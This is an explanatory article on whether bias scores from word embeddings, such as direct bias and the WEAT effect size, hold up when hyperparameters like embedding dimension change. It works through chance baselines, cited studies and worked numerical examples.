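# Do Embedding Bias Scores and Algorithm Rankings Survive a Change of Hyperparameters?

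## How bias is measured in word embeddings

A word embedding is a vector of numbers that represents a word. An algorithm learns it from the words that occur nearby in a large body of text, called the corpus. Words that occur in similar contexts get similar vectors, so the vector for *nurse* is closer to the one for *doctor* than to the one for *gravel*. Search engines, text classifiers and other language software have used these vectors to represent what words mean. Because the vectors are learned from ordinary writing, they also reflect its associations, including stereotypes about gender and race. Researchers began measuring those associations around 2016, and have since used the measurements to study the texts and to compare the algorithms that produce the vectors.

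Training an embedding requires first choosing hyperparameters, such as how many numbers each vector contains and how many times training passes over the corpus. Software supplies defaults, and many studies of bias keep them. Training on the same corpus with different hyperparameters produces different vectors and often a different bias score.

### From a corpus to vectors

*Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) introduced two algorithms that were soon distributed together in a program called word2vec. Skip-gram goes through the corpus word by word, using the current word's vector to predict the words around it and adjusting the vectors slightly after each error. Continuous bag of words, or CBOW, averages the vectors of the surrounding words to predict the word in the middle.

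Predicting a word outright means computing a probability for every word in the vocabulary, which can hold millions of entries. Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, replaced this with a cheaper exercise called negative sampling. For each real pair of a word w and a neighbour c, the algorithm draws k other words at random, n₁ to nₖ, and adjusts the vectors to raise the value of

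log σ(w · c) + log σ(−w · n₁) + … + log σ(−w · nₖ)

The dot product w · c multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds the results, and σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. The expression grows when a word's vector points in a similar direction to those of its real neighbours and away from those of random words. Skip-gram trained this way is called SGNS. During training, every word has two vectors, one as the current word and one as a neighbour, and users of word2vec normally keep only the current-word vector.

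Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, started from counts. They observed that ratios of co-occurrence carry meaning: in a corpus of 6 billion words, *solid* was 8.9 times as probable near *ice* as near *steam*, *gas* was about twelve times less probable, and *water* was nearly as probable near one as near the other. Their algorithm, also called GloVe, first tabulates how often each pair of words occurs together, a count X, and then looks for vectors that satisfy

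w · c + b + b′ ≈ log X

where b and b′ are constants, one for each word of the pair. It minimises the squared error of this equation over all pairs with a count above zero. Frequent pairs weigh more, up to a ceiling: a pair with a count of 100 or more has weight 1, and a pair with a count of 10 has weight 0.18.

GloVe learns two vectors for each word and outputs their sum. *Improving Distributional Similarity with Lessons Learned from Word Embeddings* (Levy, Goldberg and Dagan, 2015) showed that similarity between summed vectors reflects both whether two words have similar neighbours and whether they occur near each other. A bias score from GloVe vectors therefore depends partly on whether, for example, *she* and *nurse* occur near each other in the text. A score from the vectors word2vec usually outputs depends more on the neighbours the two words share.

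*Enriching Word Vectors with Subword Information* (Bojanowski, Grave and colleagues, 2016) introduced the fourth algorithm, fastText. FastText keeps the training procedure of SGNS but builds each word's vector as a sum of vectors for its character sequences. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) lists the three-character sequences of *where*: `<wh`, `whe`, `her`, `ere` and `re>`, with angle brackets marking the edges of the word. FastText uses every sequence of three to six characters, plus the whole word. *Waitress* and *actress* therefore share part of their vectors through `tress`, even if writers use the two words differently. A word absent from the corpus can still get a vector from its parts.

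### What each setting does during training

The embedding dimension is the number of values in each word vector. More values allow finer distinctions if the corpus is large enough to learn them. Mikolov and colleagues tested CBOW on analogy questions (*big* is to *bigger* as *small* is to what?). Raising the dimension from 50 to 600 increased accuracy from 13.4% to 24.0% with 24 million words of training text, and from 23.2% to 50.4% with 783 million. For GloVe, Pennington and colleagues found diminishing returns beyond about 200 dimensions. Most early authors picked a dimension with analogy accuracy in mind and had no reason to consider its effect on bias scores.

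Window size is the number of words on each side of a word that count as its context. In GloVe's tests, small windows did better on grammatical analogies and large ones on analogies of meaning, which fits the intuition that grammar depends on immediate neighbours. Word2vec and GloVe weight context words differently, even at the same window size. For each word, word2vec draws the actual window at random, from 1 up to the stated maximum. Levy and colleagues point out that this amounts to weighting context words by distance, so a window of five gives weights of 5/5, 4/5, 3/5, 2/5 and 1/5. GloVe weights a word d places away by 1/d. With a window of five, a neighbour two places away therefore counts 0.8 in word2vec and 0.5 in GloVe. Widening the window to ten raises the weight of a neighbour five places away from 0.2 to 0.6 in word2vec but leaves it at 0.2 in GloVe.

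Word2vec also randomly discards occurrences of very frequent words before it forms the pairs. At the usual threshold, it discards about 97% of the occurrences of a word that makes up 1% of the text. This brings the remaining words closer together, so the window can include words that were further apart in the original text than its nominal size.

An epoch, or iteration, is one training pass over the corpus or, in GloVe, which first reduces the corpus to a table, one pass over that table. In word2vec and fastText, the size of each adjustment shrinks steadily to zero by the end of the last epoch. The first five epochs of a ten-epoch run therefore differ from a five-epoch run, because the adjustments are larger at every point after the start. Bojanowski and colleagues made five passes. Pennington and colleagues made 50 passes over their table for vectors of fewer than 300 dimensions and 100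 for longer ones.

The number of negative samples, k, exists in SGNS, CBOW and fastText but has no counterpart in GloVe. Mikolov and colleagues recommended 5 to 20 for small corpora and 2 to 5 for large ones. A higher k gives a better estimate of what random words look like. It also changes the target of training. Levy and colleagues explain that SGNS reaches its optimum when

w · c = PMI(w, c) − log k

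where PMI, pointwise mutual information, is the logarithm of how much more often two words occur together than they would by chance. Going from 5 to 15 negative samples lowers the target for every pair by log 3, or about 1.1. The corpus has not changed at all.

Last, the random seed fixes the random choices in training: the starting values of the vectors and, in word2vec, also the window drawn for each word, the negative samples and the frequent words to discard. Two seeds give two different sets of vectors from the same text. Even the same seed may give different vectors on different runs. According to the documentation of Gensim, a widely used library for training word vectors, an exact repeat requires a single thread, because parallel threads update the vectors in an order that varies from run to run. Researchers who download ready-made vectors don't see this variation, but those vectors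 are still the result of one random run, as Du, Fang and Nguyen (2021) point out in *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures*.

### Cosine similarity and direct bias

Nearly every bias score starts from the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The double bars stand for a vector's length. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. It does not depend on the vectors' lengths. It also stays the same if the whole set of vectors is rotated, so one can compare cosines from two training runs but not the vectors' raw coordinates.

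Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, used the cosine to define direct bias. They took ten pairs of words that differ mainly in gender, among them *she* and *he*, *daughter* and *son*, *Mary* and *John*, and subtracted one vector from the other in each pair. The ten differences are not parallel, since *man* has uses that *woman* lacks and each pair has associations of its own. But one direction accounts for most of the variation among them, and Bolukbasi and colleagues took this direction, the first principal component, as the gender direction g. Next comes a list N of words that ought to be neutral, such as occupations. Direct bias is the average over that list:

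DirectBias = (1/|N|) Σ |cos(w, g)|ᶜ, summed over every word w in N

The exponent c sets how strict the measure is. At c = 0, any nonzero cosine with the gender direction counts as 1. At c = 1, the version that later work examines, the score is the average absolute cosine, so positive and negative cosines do not cancel. For example, two words with cosines of 0.10 and −0.06 give a direct bias of 0.08, although their plain average is 0.02.

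Bolukbasi and colleagues obtained an average cosine of 0.08 for 327 occupations in a 300-dimensional word2vec embedding of Google News, and they read this as confirmation that many occupation words have a substantial gender component. The formula sets no threshold for "substantial". A cosine of 0.08 corresponds to an angle of about 85 degrees, close to a right angle, and whether 0.08 is large depends on how large cosines tend to be in that embedding.

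### The Word Embedding Association Test

Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, took their model from psychology. The Implicit Association Test measures how quickly people pair one group of words with another; the Word Embedding Association Test, or WEAT, substitutes cosines for reaction times. It needs two equally large sets of target words, X and Y (say, mathematics and the arts), and two sets of attribute words, A and B (say, male and female words). The association of a single word w is the difference between two averages:

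s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B

The test statistic adds up the associations of the words in X and subtracts those of the words in Y. The effect size standardises the difference:

effect size = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) / (standard deviation of s over X and Y together)

To illustrate the arithmetic with invented cosines, let X be *algebra* and *geometry*, Y be *poetry* and *dance*, A be *he* and *man*, and B be *she* and *woman*.

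| Target word | cos with *he* | cos with *man* | cos with *she* | cos with *woman* | Association s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *algebra* | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| *geometry* | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| *poetry* | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.24 | −0.06 |
| *dance* | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.22 | −0.10 |

For *algebra*, the male average is 0.28 and the female average is 0.16, so s is 0.12. The test statistic is (0.12 + 0.04) − (−0.06 − 0.10) = 0.32. The two group means are 0.08 and −0.08, a difference of 0.16. The standard deviation of the four associations is 0.086, so the effect size is 0.16 / 0.086, or 1.86. The effect size ranges from −2 to 2 if the standard deviation is calculated with the number of words as the divisor. Using one less than the number of words, as many statistical packages do, gives an effect size of 1.61 here. The published formula has only "std-dev"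 and doesn't specify the divisor, so two programs can compute different effect sizes from the same vectors.

The permutation test measures how often an arbitrary regrouping of the target words would give a larger statistic. Caliskan and colleagues describe it in prose as shuffling the attribute words, but their formula regroups the targets, as does the version in Lauscher and Glavaš (2019), *Are We Consistently Biased?* Four target words can be split into two pairs in six ways, which give statistics of 0.32, 0.12, 0.04, −0.04, −0.12 and −0.32. None exceeds the observed value of 0.32, so the p-value is one in six if the observed grouping is counted, as is prudent. That is not significant by the usual standards, even though the effect size is near the maximum. With eight words in each set there are 12,870 groupings, so much smaller p-values are possible. In one test of that size, Caliskan and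 colleagues found male names closer to career words and female names closer to family words, with an effect size of 1.81 and a p-value below 0.001.

The effect size measures how far apart the two groups of words are, relative to their spread. If every cosine in the table were halved, the test statistic would drop to 0.16 and direct bias would halve, but the effect size would stay at 1.86 because its numerator and denominator would shrink together. If the four associations were instead 0.09, 0.07, −0.08 and −0.08, the difference between the group means would still be 0.16, but the effect size would rise to 1.99 because the associations within each group would be closer together. A hyperparameter setting can therefore change one measure without changing another.

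### Corpus, vectors or algorithm

A bias score such as 0.08 or 1.81 is calculated from one particular set of vectors, but researchers have interpreted such scores as describing different things. Caliskan and colleagues concluded in the abstract of their article's journal version that "text corpora contain recoverable and accurate imprints of our historic biases". On this interpretation, the score describes the corpus and the embedding is a tool for measuring it, so any sensible choice of settings should give about the same result.

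Bolukbasi and colleagues defined bias more narrowly, as a property of an embedding, meaning one trained set of vectors. That property matters to someone about to use those vectors in a product. Mirzaev, Schulte and colleagues (2019), in *Considerations for the Interpretation of Bias Measures of Word Embeddings*, argue that bias scores may support only claims about a single embedding, because the scores depend so heavily on the settings used to train the vectors.

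Lauscher and Glavaš attributed the scores to the algorithm. They compared vectors that several algorithms had produced from English Wikipedia, found different effect sizes, and inferred that embedding models "may accentuate or diminish biases expressed in text". This interpretation requires the most evidence, because a difference between two sets of vectors can be attributed to the algorithms only if it persists when the seed and settings change. One trained set per algorithm is not enough to establish that.

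Some evidence supports the corpus reading. Caliskan and colleagues used pretrained GloVe vectors from a web crawl, partly to limit their own choices, and then repeated their tests on the Google News word2vec vectors. The gender associations of occupations in the two sets correlated at 0.88. Bolukbasi and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.81 in a similar comparison. Both comparisons changed the algorithm and the corpus at once, so the agreement is impressive. But a correlation does not measure overall size, so it would be just as high if every association in one set were half as large as in the other.

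### What a change of settings can overturn

A change of hyperparameters is most likely to affect the size of a bias score. Mirzaev and colleagues found that direct bias falls steadily as the embedding dimension rises, even when the text stays the same, so a reported direct bias of 0.08 depends partly on the dimension chosen.

Bias scores can change while their order stays the same. If corpus P scores 0.10 and corpus Q 0.08 with 100-dimensional vectors, and they score 0.06 and 0.05 with 300-dimensional vectors, both scores have changed but P is still the more biased. Similarly, *nurse* may remain the most female-leaning occupation while its cosine with the gender direction shrinks. A researcher can protect such comparisons by training embeddings on every corpus with the same algorithm and settings, although an order that holds under one configuration may still reverse under another.

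The ranking of algorithms has no such protection, because different algorithms cannot be given identical settings. Word2vec and GloVe weight the context in a window of ten differently, an iteration of GloVe runs over a table of counts while an epoch of SGNS runs over the text, and GloVe does not use negative samples. Pennington and colleagues faced this problem when they compared the accuracy of GloVe and word2vec. They held dimension, window, corpus and vocabulary fixed and wanted to equalise training time as well, but the word2vec code at the time allowed only one epoch, so they varied the number of negative samples instead. They left the other settings at their defaults and acknowledged that they were assuming these were close to optimal.

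Comparing algorithms at their default settings does not compare them under equal conditions. Du and colleagues ran SGNS with a window of 5 and 5 iterations, and GloVe with a window of 15 and 15 iterations, because those were the software defaults. They warned that, without tuning, their results do not necessarily show which algorithm is more reliable. Suppose SGNS scores 0.07 on direct bias and GloVe scores 0.06 in such a comparison. If the SGNS score can vary from 0.04 to 0.10 under reasonable settings, and the GloVe score from 0.05 to 0.09, the difference of 0.01 may come entirely from the defaults.

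The remedy would be to tune each algorithm by choosing its settings according to a stated criterion. Levy and colleagues showed that tuning can erase apparent differences in accuracy between algorithms. The question for bias is whether an algorithm that scores as less biased than another at default settings still does so after a researcher has tuned both.

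## Embedding dimension and the direct bias score

Mirzaev and colleagues measured how direct bias changes with the embedding dimension. They trained skip-gram vectors on a sample of 23,000 Wikipedia articles with a vocabulary of 50,000 words, changing only the dimension between runs. They also scored Stanford University's published GloVe vectors for Twitter, for Wikipedia combined with a newswire archive, and for Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages. Across all these vectors, the dimension ranged from 25 to 512.

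They state explicitly that each difference enters the calculation of the gender direction twice, once as *she* minus *he* and once as *he* minus *she*. Principal component analysis normally subtracts the average of its inputs first. If ten differences pointed in nearly the same direction, this would remove what they have in common. Including both signs makes the average zero, so the first component follows the direction that the differences share.

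### Scores for the same text at different dimensions

At 256 dimensions the scores of individual professions looked sensible, with *commander* leaning male and *nurse* leaning female. As the dimension rose, the cosines of all the professions moved closer to zero and direct bias fell. The same happened with the public GloVe vectors. Changing the dimension affected the score more than changing the corpus did.

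Whether Twitter or Wikipedia scored as more biased depended on the dimension. Mirzaev and colleagues nevertheless accept that direct bias may rank corpora meaningfully when the settings are the same for each. The public vectors provide few data points. Stanford had published its Common Crawl vectors only at 300 dimensions, so they can't show how the score changes with dimension.

The order of the professions was more stable. Mirzaev and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the share of profession pairs that two embeddings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite order. A tau of 0.8, for example, means that 90% of the pairs keep their order. Agreement was unstable among low-dimensional embeddings and good from about 128 dimensions upwards. The researchers report no repeated runs with different seeds, so some of the disagreement at low dimensions may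 be ordinary variation between runs.

### The cosine expected by chance

We would expect a decline like this from geometry alone. Suppose an embedding contained no gender information and its word vectors pointed in random directions. If we scale every vector to length 1 and rotate the axes so that the first lies along the gender direction, a word's cosine with that direction is its first coordinate. The squares of the word's d coordinates add up to 1, and no axis differs from any other, so each square averages 1/d. A typical cosine is therefore about 1/√d in size, and may be positive or negative.

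*ABID* (2020), a paper on estimating the dimension of data from angles, gives the exact distribution of these cosines, which has a mean of 0 and a mean square of 1/d. At the dimensions of word embeddings it is close to a normal curve with standard deviation 1/√d, as *Accumulated Random Distances in High Dimensions* (2020) derives. The average absolute value of such a curve is √(2/π), about 0.80, times its standard deviation. The direct bias to expect from random directions is therefore

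expected |cos| ≈ √(2 / (πd))

| Embedding dimension d | Typical cosine, 1/√d | Expected direct bias, √(2/(πd)) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.200 | 0.160 |
| 50 | 0.141 | 0.113 |
| 100 | 0.100 | 0.080 |
| 200 | 0.071 | 0.056 |
| 300 | 0.058 | 0.046 |
| 512 | 0.044 | 0.035 |

The result holds for any gender direction, as long as the word vectors are random relative to it. It is one case of the general rule that random vectors in high dimensions are almost always nearly at right angles, which Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013) call folklore in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*.

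Mirzaev and colleagues describe the decline they observed as exponential, which would mean that the score halves each time a fixed number of dimensions is added. The score expected from random directions falls more slowly, halving each time the number of dimensions quadruples. Even so, this chance score drops by almost two thirds between 25 and 200 dimensions without any change in the text, and differences between corpora have to be distinguished from that drop.

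Bolukbasi and colleagues reported a direct bias of 0.08 for Google News, using 300-dimensional vectors. Random directions would produce a score of 0.08 in a 100-dimensional embedding, but only 0.046 in 300 dimensions. The reported score is well above chance, because the average over 327 random 300-dimensional vectors would typically differ from 0.046 by only about 0.002. If the professions' cosines roughly follow a normal curve around zero, a score of 0.08 puts about 1% of a profession vector's squared length along the gender direction, about three times the 0.33% along an average direction. So the professions do have a gender component, but the raw score of 0.08 doesn't show how far it exceeds chance.

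To check that their ten gender differences share a direction, Bolukbasi and colleagues drew 1,000 sets of ten random unit vectors in 300 dimensions. They found that the first principal component stood out much less in these sets than in the real differences. They made no such comparison for the direct bias score.

The omission can still affect conclusions. Dwyer, Francis and Tyagi (2025), in *A Pilot Study into Bias in Natural Language Processing*, a research note from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, compared six sets of vectors with 300, 384 or 768 dimensions. They measured the cosine of every word with directions for gender, age, ethnicity and three other characteristics, and expected both the mean and the standard deviation to be close to zero in an unbiased embedding. For the Google News vectors, the means were near zero but the standard deviations ran from 5.8 to 7.6, apparently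 in hundredths, which they took as large variability between words. On that scale, random directions in 300 dimensions have a standard deviation of 5.8, so the lowest value is no evidence of bias and the highest is about 30% above chance. The vectors from BERT, a language model, had the largest standard deviations of the six sets, although chance gives only 3.6 in their 768 dimensions, so correcting for dimension makes them stand out even more.

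### A baseline from the embedding itself

Trained word vectors are not random directions, so the formula can give an inaccurate estimate of the score expected by chance in a real embedding. One reason is that word vectors tend to point in a similar direction, which raises the cosines between unrelated words, and this effect varies with word frequency. *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings* (2022) averaged the cosines of 500 random word pairs for each combination of frequencies in embeddings trained on Wikipedia, and found higher cosines between frequent words. A list of common professions may therefore score differently from a list of rare ones for reasons unrelated to gender.

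The vectors also spread unevenly over the dimensions. If a 300-dimensional embedding used only 100 of its dimensions, and used those equally, the chance score would be 0.080 instead of 0.046. Real embeddings are less extreme, but they do vary much more along some directions than others. If the gender direction lies near one of these, all sorts of words will have large cosines with it. Finally, professions resemble one another, so the 327 on the list are not independent draws, and the margin of 0.002 given above is too narrow.

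Mirzaev and colleagues drew 1,000 random word pairs from the vocabulary common to all their corpora and averaged the absolute cosines in each embedding. These averages also fell as the dimension rose, but they ranged from roughly 0.07 to 0.30, and in the higher-dimensional embeddings they stayed well above the values for random directions. This average is a better baseline than the formula because it comes from the same vectors as the bias score, so it already includes their common lean, their uneven spread and any other effects of training. Dividing direct bias by it gives a ratio that is at least approximately comparable across dimensions.

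The comparison is approximate because the gender direction comes from differences such as *she* minus *he*, which cancel whatever the two words have in common. The component that word vectors share therefore raises the cosine between two ordinary words more than it raises a word's cosine with the gender direction. A closer control would replace the professions with random words of similar frequency and average their absolute cosines with the same gender direction.

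Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak (2024), in *A Bayesian Approach to Uncertainty in Word Embedding Bias Estimation*, use control words in a similar way. They compiled one list of neutral words, such as *tomato* and *ballpark*, and another of words about everyday human life, such as *breakfast* and *walk*. They included the second list because words about people may be closer to gendered or religious words even when no stereotype is involved. In their example from Reddit vectors, earlier researchers had taken an average cosine of about 0.14 between religious words and stereotypes as a sign of bias, but 44% of the cosines between religious words and neutral words in the same vectors were larger than that in absolute value.

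Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak also put the standard deviation of cosines in large samples of neutral words at about 0.08. If those cosines are normally distributed around zero, their average absolute value is 0.064, which is closer to the professions' score of 0.08 than the theoretical 0.046 is. The comparison is only suggestive, because their cosines are between pairs of words, not between words and a gender direction. But the professions' score in Google News may exceed that of ordinary words by less than the formula implies.

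### Whether more dimensions reduce bias

Sesari, Hort and Sarro (2022), in *An Empirical Study on the Fairness of Pre-trained Word Embeddings*, scored 15 public embeddings with four measures, including direct bias, and concluded that "small vector lengths lead to a higher bias", where length means the number of dimensions. If the difference were in the embeddings' bias and not only in how the measures behave, a developer could reduce bias by choosing 300 dimensions over 50.

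Mirzaev and colleagues considered this conclusion for direct bias and rejected it. They attribute the downward slope to how cosines behave in high-dimensional spaces, since arbitrary word pairs become less similar too. Suppose an embedding scores 0.16 at 50 dimensions and 0.08 at 300 (invented figures). The score has halved, but its ratio to the chance value has risen from 1.4 to 1.7, so gender has become more prominent in the professions' vectors relative to other directions.

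A proportional drop in all cosines has a practical effect in only a narrow set of uses. One is a program that treats two words as related only when their cosine exceeds a fixed threshold. After the drop, it would link *nurse* to *she* less often, but it would also find fewer links of every other kind, and its designer would probably lower the threshold. A search engine that ranks documents by cosine would give the same ranking as before.

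The geometric objection does not apply to WEAT, because uniform shrinkage leaves its effect size unchanged. However, *Effect of dimensionality change on the bias of word embeddings* (Rai and Awekar, 2023) found no consistent direction of change in WEAT scores either.

Mirzaev and colleagues suggest projecting high-dimensional vectors with low direct bias into a space of fewer dimensions to see whether the bias returns. But it could return by chance. If two vectors are at right angles in 300 dimensions, projecting them onto 50 random dimensions will leave them with a typical cosine of about 0.14. Direct bias would rise to around 0.11 even if it had been zero before. The experiment could be informative only if the researcher also projected control words and the professions' cosines grew more than those of the control words.

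Dwyer and colleagues found that an embedding can have a very low direct bias and still keep its gender associations. They applied Bolukbasi and colleagues' hard debiasing, which subtracts a word vector's component along the gender direction and so brings its cosine with that direction to zero. They took the 5,000 words that had leaned most strongly towards either gender before debiasing and gave a simple classifier the original leanings of 1,000 of them. The classifier predicted the leaning of each of the other 4,000 from the five words, among those 1,000, with the most similar debiased vectors. For GloVe it was right 92% of the time. Words with the same stereotype were still close to one another, which direct bias does not measure. A fall in direct bias at higher dimensions is even weaker evidence of less bias, since nothing in the training removed gender information. Choosing a dimension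 for its low direct bias would also tend to mean choosing the largest one available.

### Uncertainty from the choice of words

A direct bias score also depends on which gendered pairs and neutral words the researcher lists. Mirzaev and colleagues argue that no one can defend any selection as the only correct one, so researchers should treat it as a sample from a larger set of suitable words. They estimated the resulting uncertainty with a bootstrap, which draws from the existing lists at random, with repetition, until the new lists are as long as the old ones. They recalculated the gender direction and the score for each new set of lists. With ten gendered pairs, a typical draw contains only six or seven different pairs, so the direction shifts from draw to draw.

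They applied this to 200-dimensional GloVe vectors from several Reddit forums. The politics forum had a higher average score than the pictures forum, but the difference was well within the variation from word choice (p > 0.5). The programming forum scored higher than the politics forum by a margin that word choice probably could not explain (p < 0.001). Changing the words at a fixed dimension moved the scores less than changing the dimension did, but often more than the forums differed from one another. Small differences in direct bias between corpora are therefore hard to interpret without an error margin.

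The bootstrap p-values cover only part of the uncertainty. They are based on one set of vectors per forum at 200 dimensions, so they omit variation from the random seed and the other settings. They also depend on how well the original lists represent suitable words, because resampling cannot add a missing word. The method may overstate the uncertainty in the difference between two forums if each was scored on different resampled lists. When both are scored on the same list, any change that raises their scores equally leaves the difference unchanged. Mirzaev and colleagues do not specify whether they did this.

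Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak replace single scores with a Bayesian model of individual cosine distances (one minus the cosine). Their gender data consist of 14 gendered words, 25 stereotyped occupations and the control words. For each gendered word, the model estimates the average distance to each of four groups: occupations stereotyped for the same gender, occupations stereotyped for the other gender, human words and neutral words. It assumes that the averages for individual words come from a common distribution, which pulls extreme estimates towards the overall mean. The model gives a range of plausible values for each average.

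These ranges were wide. In the Google News and GloVe vectors, gendered words were about as close to occupations that matched the stereotype as to those that contradicted it. Both groups of occupations were closer to the gendered words than neutral words were, but in GloVe they were no closer than human words. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak conclude that word lists of the usual 5 to 50 words seldom give strong grounds for claiming systematic bias.

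That conclusion probably goes too far for direct bias. Their model has no term for the individual occupation, so its ranges widen if, for example, *nurse* is close to both *she* and *he* while *rancher* is far from both. A gender direction in effect measures whether *nurse* is closer to *she* than to *he*, and such differences cancel in that comparison. The wide ranges therefore don't carry over to direct bias as they stand, although the case for control words and longer lists does.

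They also use a simulation to argue that WEAT produces false confidence. They drew cosines at random for two groups of eight target words, with no bias built in, and report that 38% of 10,000 simulations gave an effect size at least as extreme as 1.27. This figure appears to be a mistake, because an effect size that large should occur in about 1% of draws for two groups of eight independent words. That is close to the p-value of 0.0086 that their own permutation test gave for the same value. Their plot of the simulated effect sizes also extends well past 2, the largest possible value. A sounder criticism is that the permutation test regroups the target words but keeps the attribute words fixed, so its p-value leaves out uncertainty from the choice of attributes.

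How long a list must be depends on the method. Using statistical bounds that assume very little about the data, Kawin Ethayarajh calculated that claiming bias with 95% confidence on a popular test set would take more than 11,903 examples. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak, who cite this calculation, consider that number unrealistic and recommend extending the lists gradually, re-estimating the uncertainty at each step. The choice of words matters too. They also cite experiments by Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson in which direct bias and three other measures changed when the researchers substituted a different gendered pair or another form of the same word.

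## Embedding dimension and the association test (WEAT)

Unlike direct bias, WEAT has some protection against shrinking cosines. If a higher dimension multiplies every cosine by the same factor, the effect size stays the same, because its numerator and the standard deviation in its denominator both shrink by that factor. The effect size also stays the same if a constant is added to every cosine, which is roughly what happens when all the vectors lean further in a common direction. Each word's association s is the difference between two average cosines, so the constant cancels. Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2024) prove the general rule in *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings* that shifting a set of numbers, or multiplying them all by a positive factor, leaves their standardised values unchanged.

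The effect size expected by chance doesn't depend on the dimension d either. If we split N target words into two equal groups at random, the effect size averages zero with a standard deviation of 2/√(N − 1), which is 0.52 for two groups of eight words and 0.29 for two groups of 25. By contrast, the direct bias expected by chance falls as 1/√d. Real target groups consist of similar words, such as flowers or first names, whose associations tend to err in the same direction, so chance can produce somewhat larger effect sizes than the formula predicts.

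The drawback of this protection is that an effect size doesn't show how large the associations are. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, demonstrate this with the smallest possible test, which has one word in each set. The test statistic for *dog* and *cat* was 0.063 with *masculine* and *feminine*, but only 0.001 with *womanly* and *manly*. Both comparisons gave the maximum effect size of 2.0, because two values always lie exactly one standard deviation from their mean. Larger word sets don't force the effect size to an extreme, but a WEAT score could still stay constant across dimensions while the associations behind it shrank almost to nothing.

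### Changes that do not cancel

A change in the associations cancels out of the effect size only if it is uniform. Suppose the average associations of two target groups differ by 0.16 and the words within each group have a standard deviation of 0.03, which gives an effect size of 1.87. If a new dimension makes the vectors noisier, so that the averages stay the same but the standard deviation within each group doubles to 0.06, the effect size drops to 1.60.

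Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026), in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, measured how much an uneven change can affect WEAT results. They whitened the vectors of seven trained models by subtracting the average vector and then rescaling the space until the vectors varied equally in every direction. Although whitening involves no retraining and treats every word the same way, it changed the statistical significance of 22 of 70 WEAT results and shifted another seven by more than 0.5. In the 300-dimensional word2vec vectors trained on Google News, the association of mathematics with male words and the arts with female words fell from 0.97 to 0.09. The association of male names with careers and female names with family fell only from 1.89 to 1.81.

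The whitened scores are not necessarily better. Whitening brought GloVe's cosines closer to people's ratings of word similarity, but it brought word2vec's slightly closer to one set of ratings and moved them slightly further from another. The experiment does show that WEAT depends on the shape of the vector space as well as on the text. Adding dimensions can also change that shape, because the extra numbers allow finer distinctions for some words than for others.

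### CBOW and fastText from 20 to 1,000 dimensions

To test the effect of dimension, Rai and Awekar trained one CBOW model and one fastText model on English Wikipedia articles from November 2022 at each of seven dimensions (20, 50, 100, 200, 300, 500 and 1,000). They ran eight of Caliskan and colleagues' tests on every model. For each test, they calculated the mean and standard deviation of the score across the seven dimensions, and the correlation (r) between score and dimension.

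| Targets; attributes | CBOW mean | CBOW deviation | CBOW r | fastText mean | fastText deviation | fastText r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers, insects; pleasant, unpleasant | 1.12 | 0.55 | −0.85 | 0.65 | 0.12 | −0.63 |
| Instruments, weapons; pleasant, unpleasant | 1.52 | 0.23 | −0.63 | 0.45 | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| European-American, African-American names; pleasant, unpleasant | 0.76 | 0.33 | −0.61 | −0.01 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
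| Male, female names; career, family | 1.85 | 0.04 | −0.84 | −0.49 | 0.30 | −0.50 |
| Mathematics, arts; male, female | 1.40 | 0.49 | −0.62 | −0.19 | 0.18 | −0.40 |
| Science, arts; male, female | 1.26 | 0.36 | −0.56 | −0.18 | 0.27 | 0.43 |
| Mental, physical disease; temporary, permanent | 1.55 | 0.11 | 0.25 | −0.15 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Young, old people's names; pleasant, unpleasant | −0.02 | 0.39 | 0.07 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.004 |

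Rai and Awekar say that WEAT ranges from −1 to 1 and the standard deviation from 0 to 1. But they report a mean of 1.85 for CBOW and a standard deviation of 1.25 for one test on the language model BERT, both outside those ranges. Most likely the results are ordinary effect sizes, which range from −2 to 2, and only the stated ranges are wrong.

CBOW's scores for male and female names hardly changed with dimension, while those for flowers and insects changed a great deal, even though the two correlations with dimension were almost identical (−0.84 and −0.85). A straight line with the reported mean, standard deviation and correlation falls from 1.88 at 20 dimensions to 1.78 at 1,000 for the names, and from about 1.5 to less than 0.2 for flowers and insects. For flowers and insects, a researcher using 20-dimensional vectors would therefore report a strong association, while one using 1,000-dimensional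 vectors might report none.

The names test is stable partly because the effect size cannot exceed 2. If the words in both groups are equally spread out, an effect size of D means that the group averages lie 2D/√(4 − D²) within-group standard deviations apart. As the score rises from 1.81 to 1.89, one standard deviation either side of the mean, this separation grows by about a third, from 4.3 to 5.8. Around 1.12, the same change in score increases the separation by only about a tenth. Some papers, including *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018), calculate the effect size with the sample standard deviation, which lowers the maximum for 16 target words to 1.94, even closer to the mean of 1.85. Still, a separation of more than four within-group standard deviations leaves little doubt that CBOW learned the association at every dimension.

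The flowers result is harder to explain, because its deviation of 0.55 is almost twice the 0.29 expected from randomly regrouping 50 words. Ono and colleagues consider the link between flowers and pleasantness so well established that a model without it probably has a distorted vector space. By that reasoning, a score near zero at 1,000 dimensions would suggest a problem with the vectors, since the Wikipedia text was the same throughout. Wikipedia may mention many flowers and insects too rarely to train 1,000 numbers well for each, but Rai and Awekar report no accuracy test that could confirm this.

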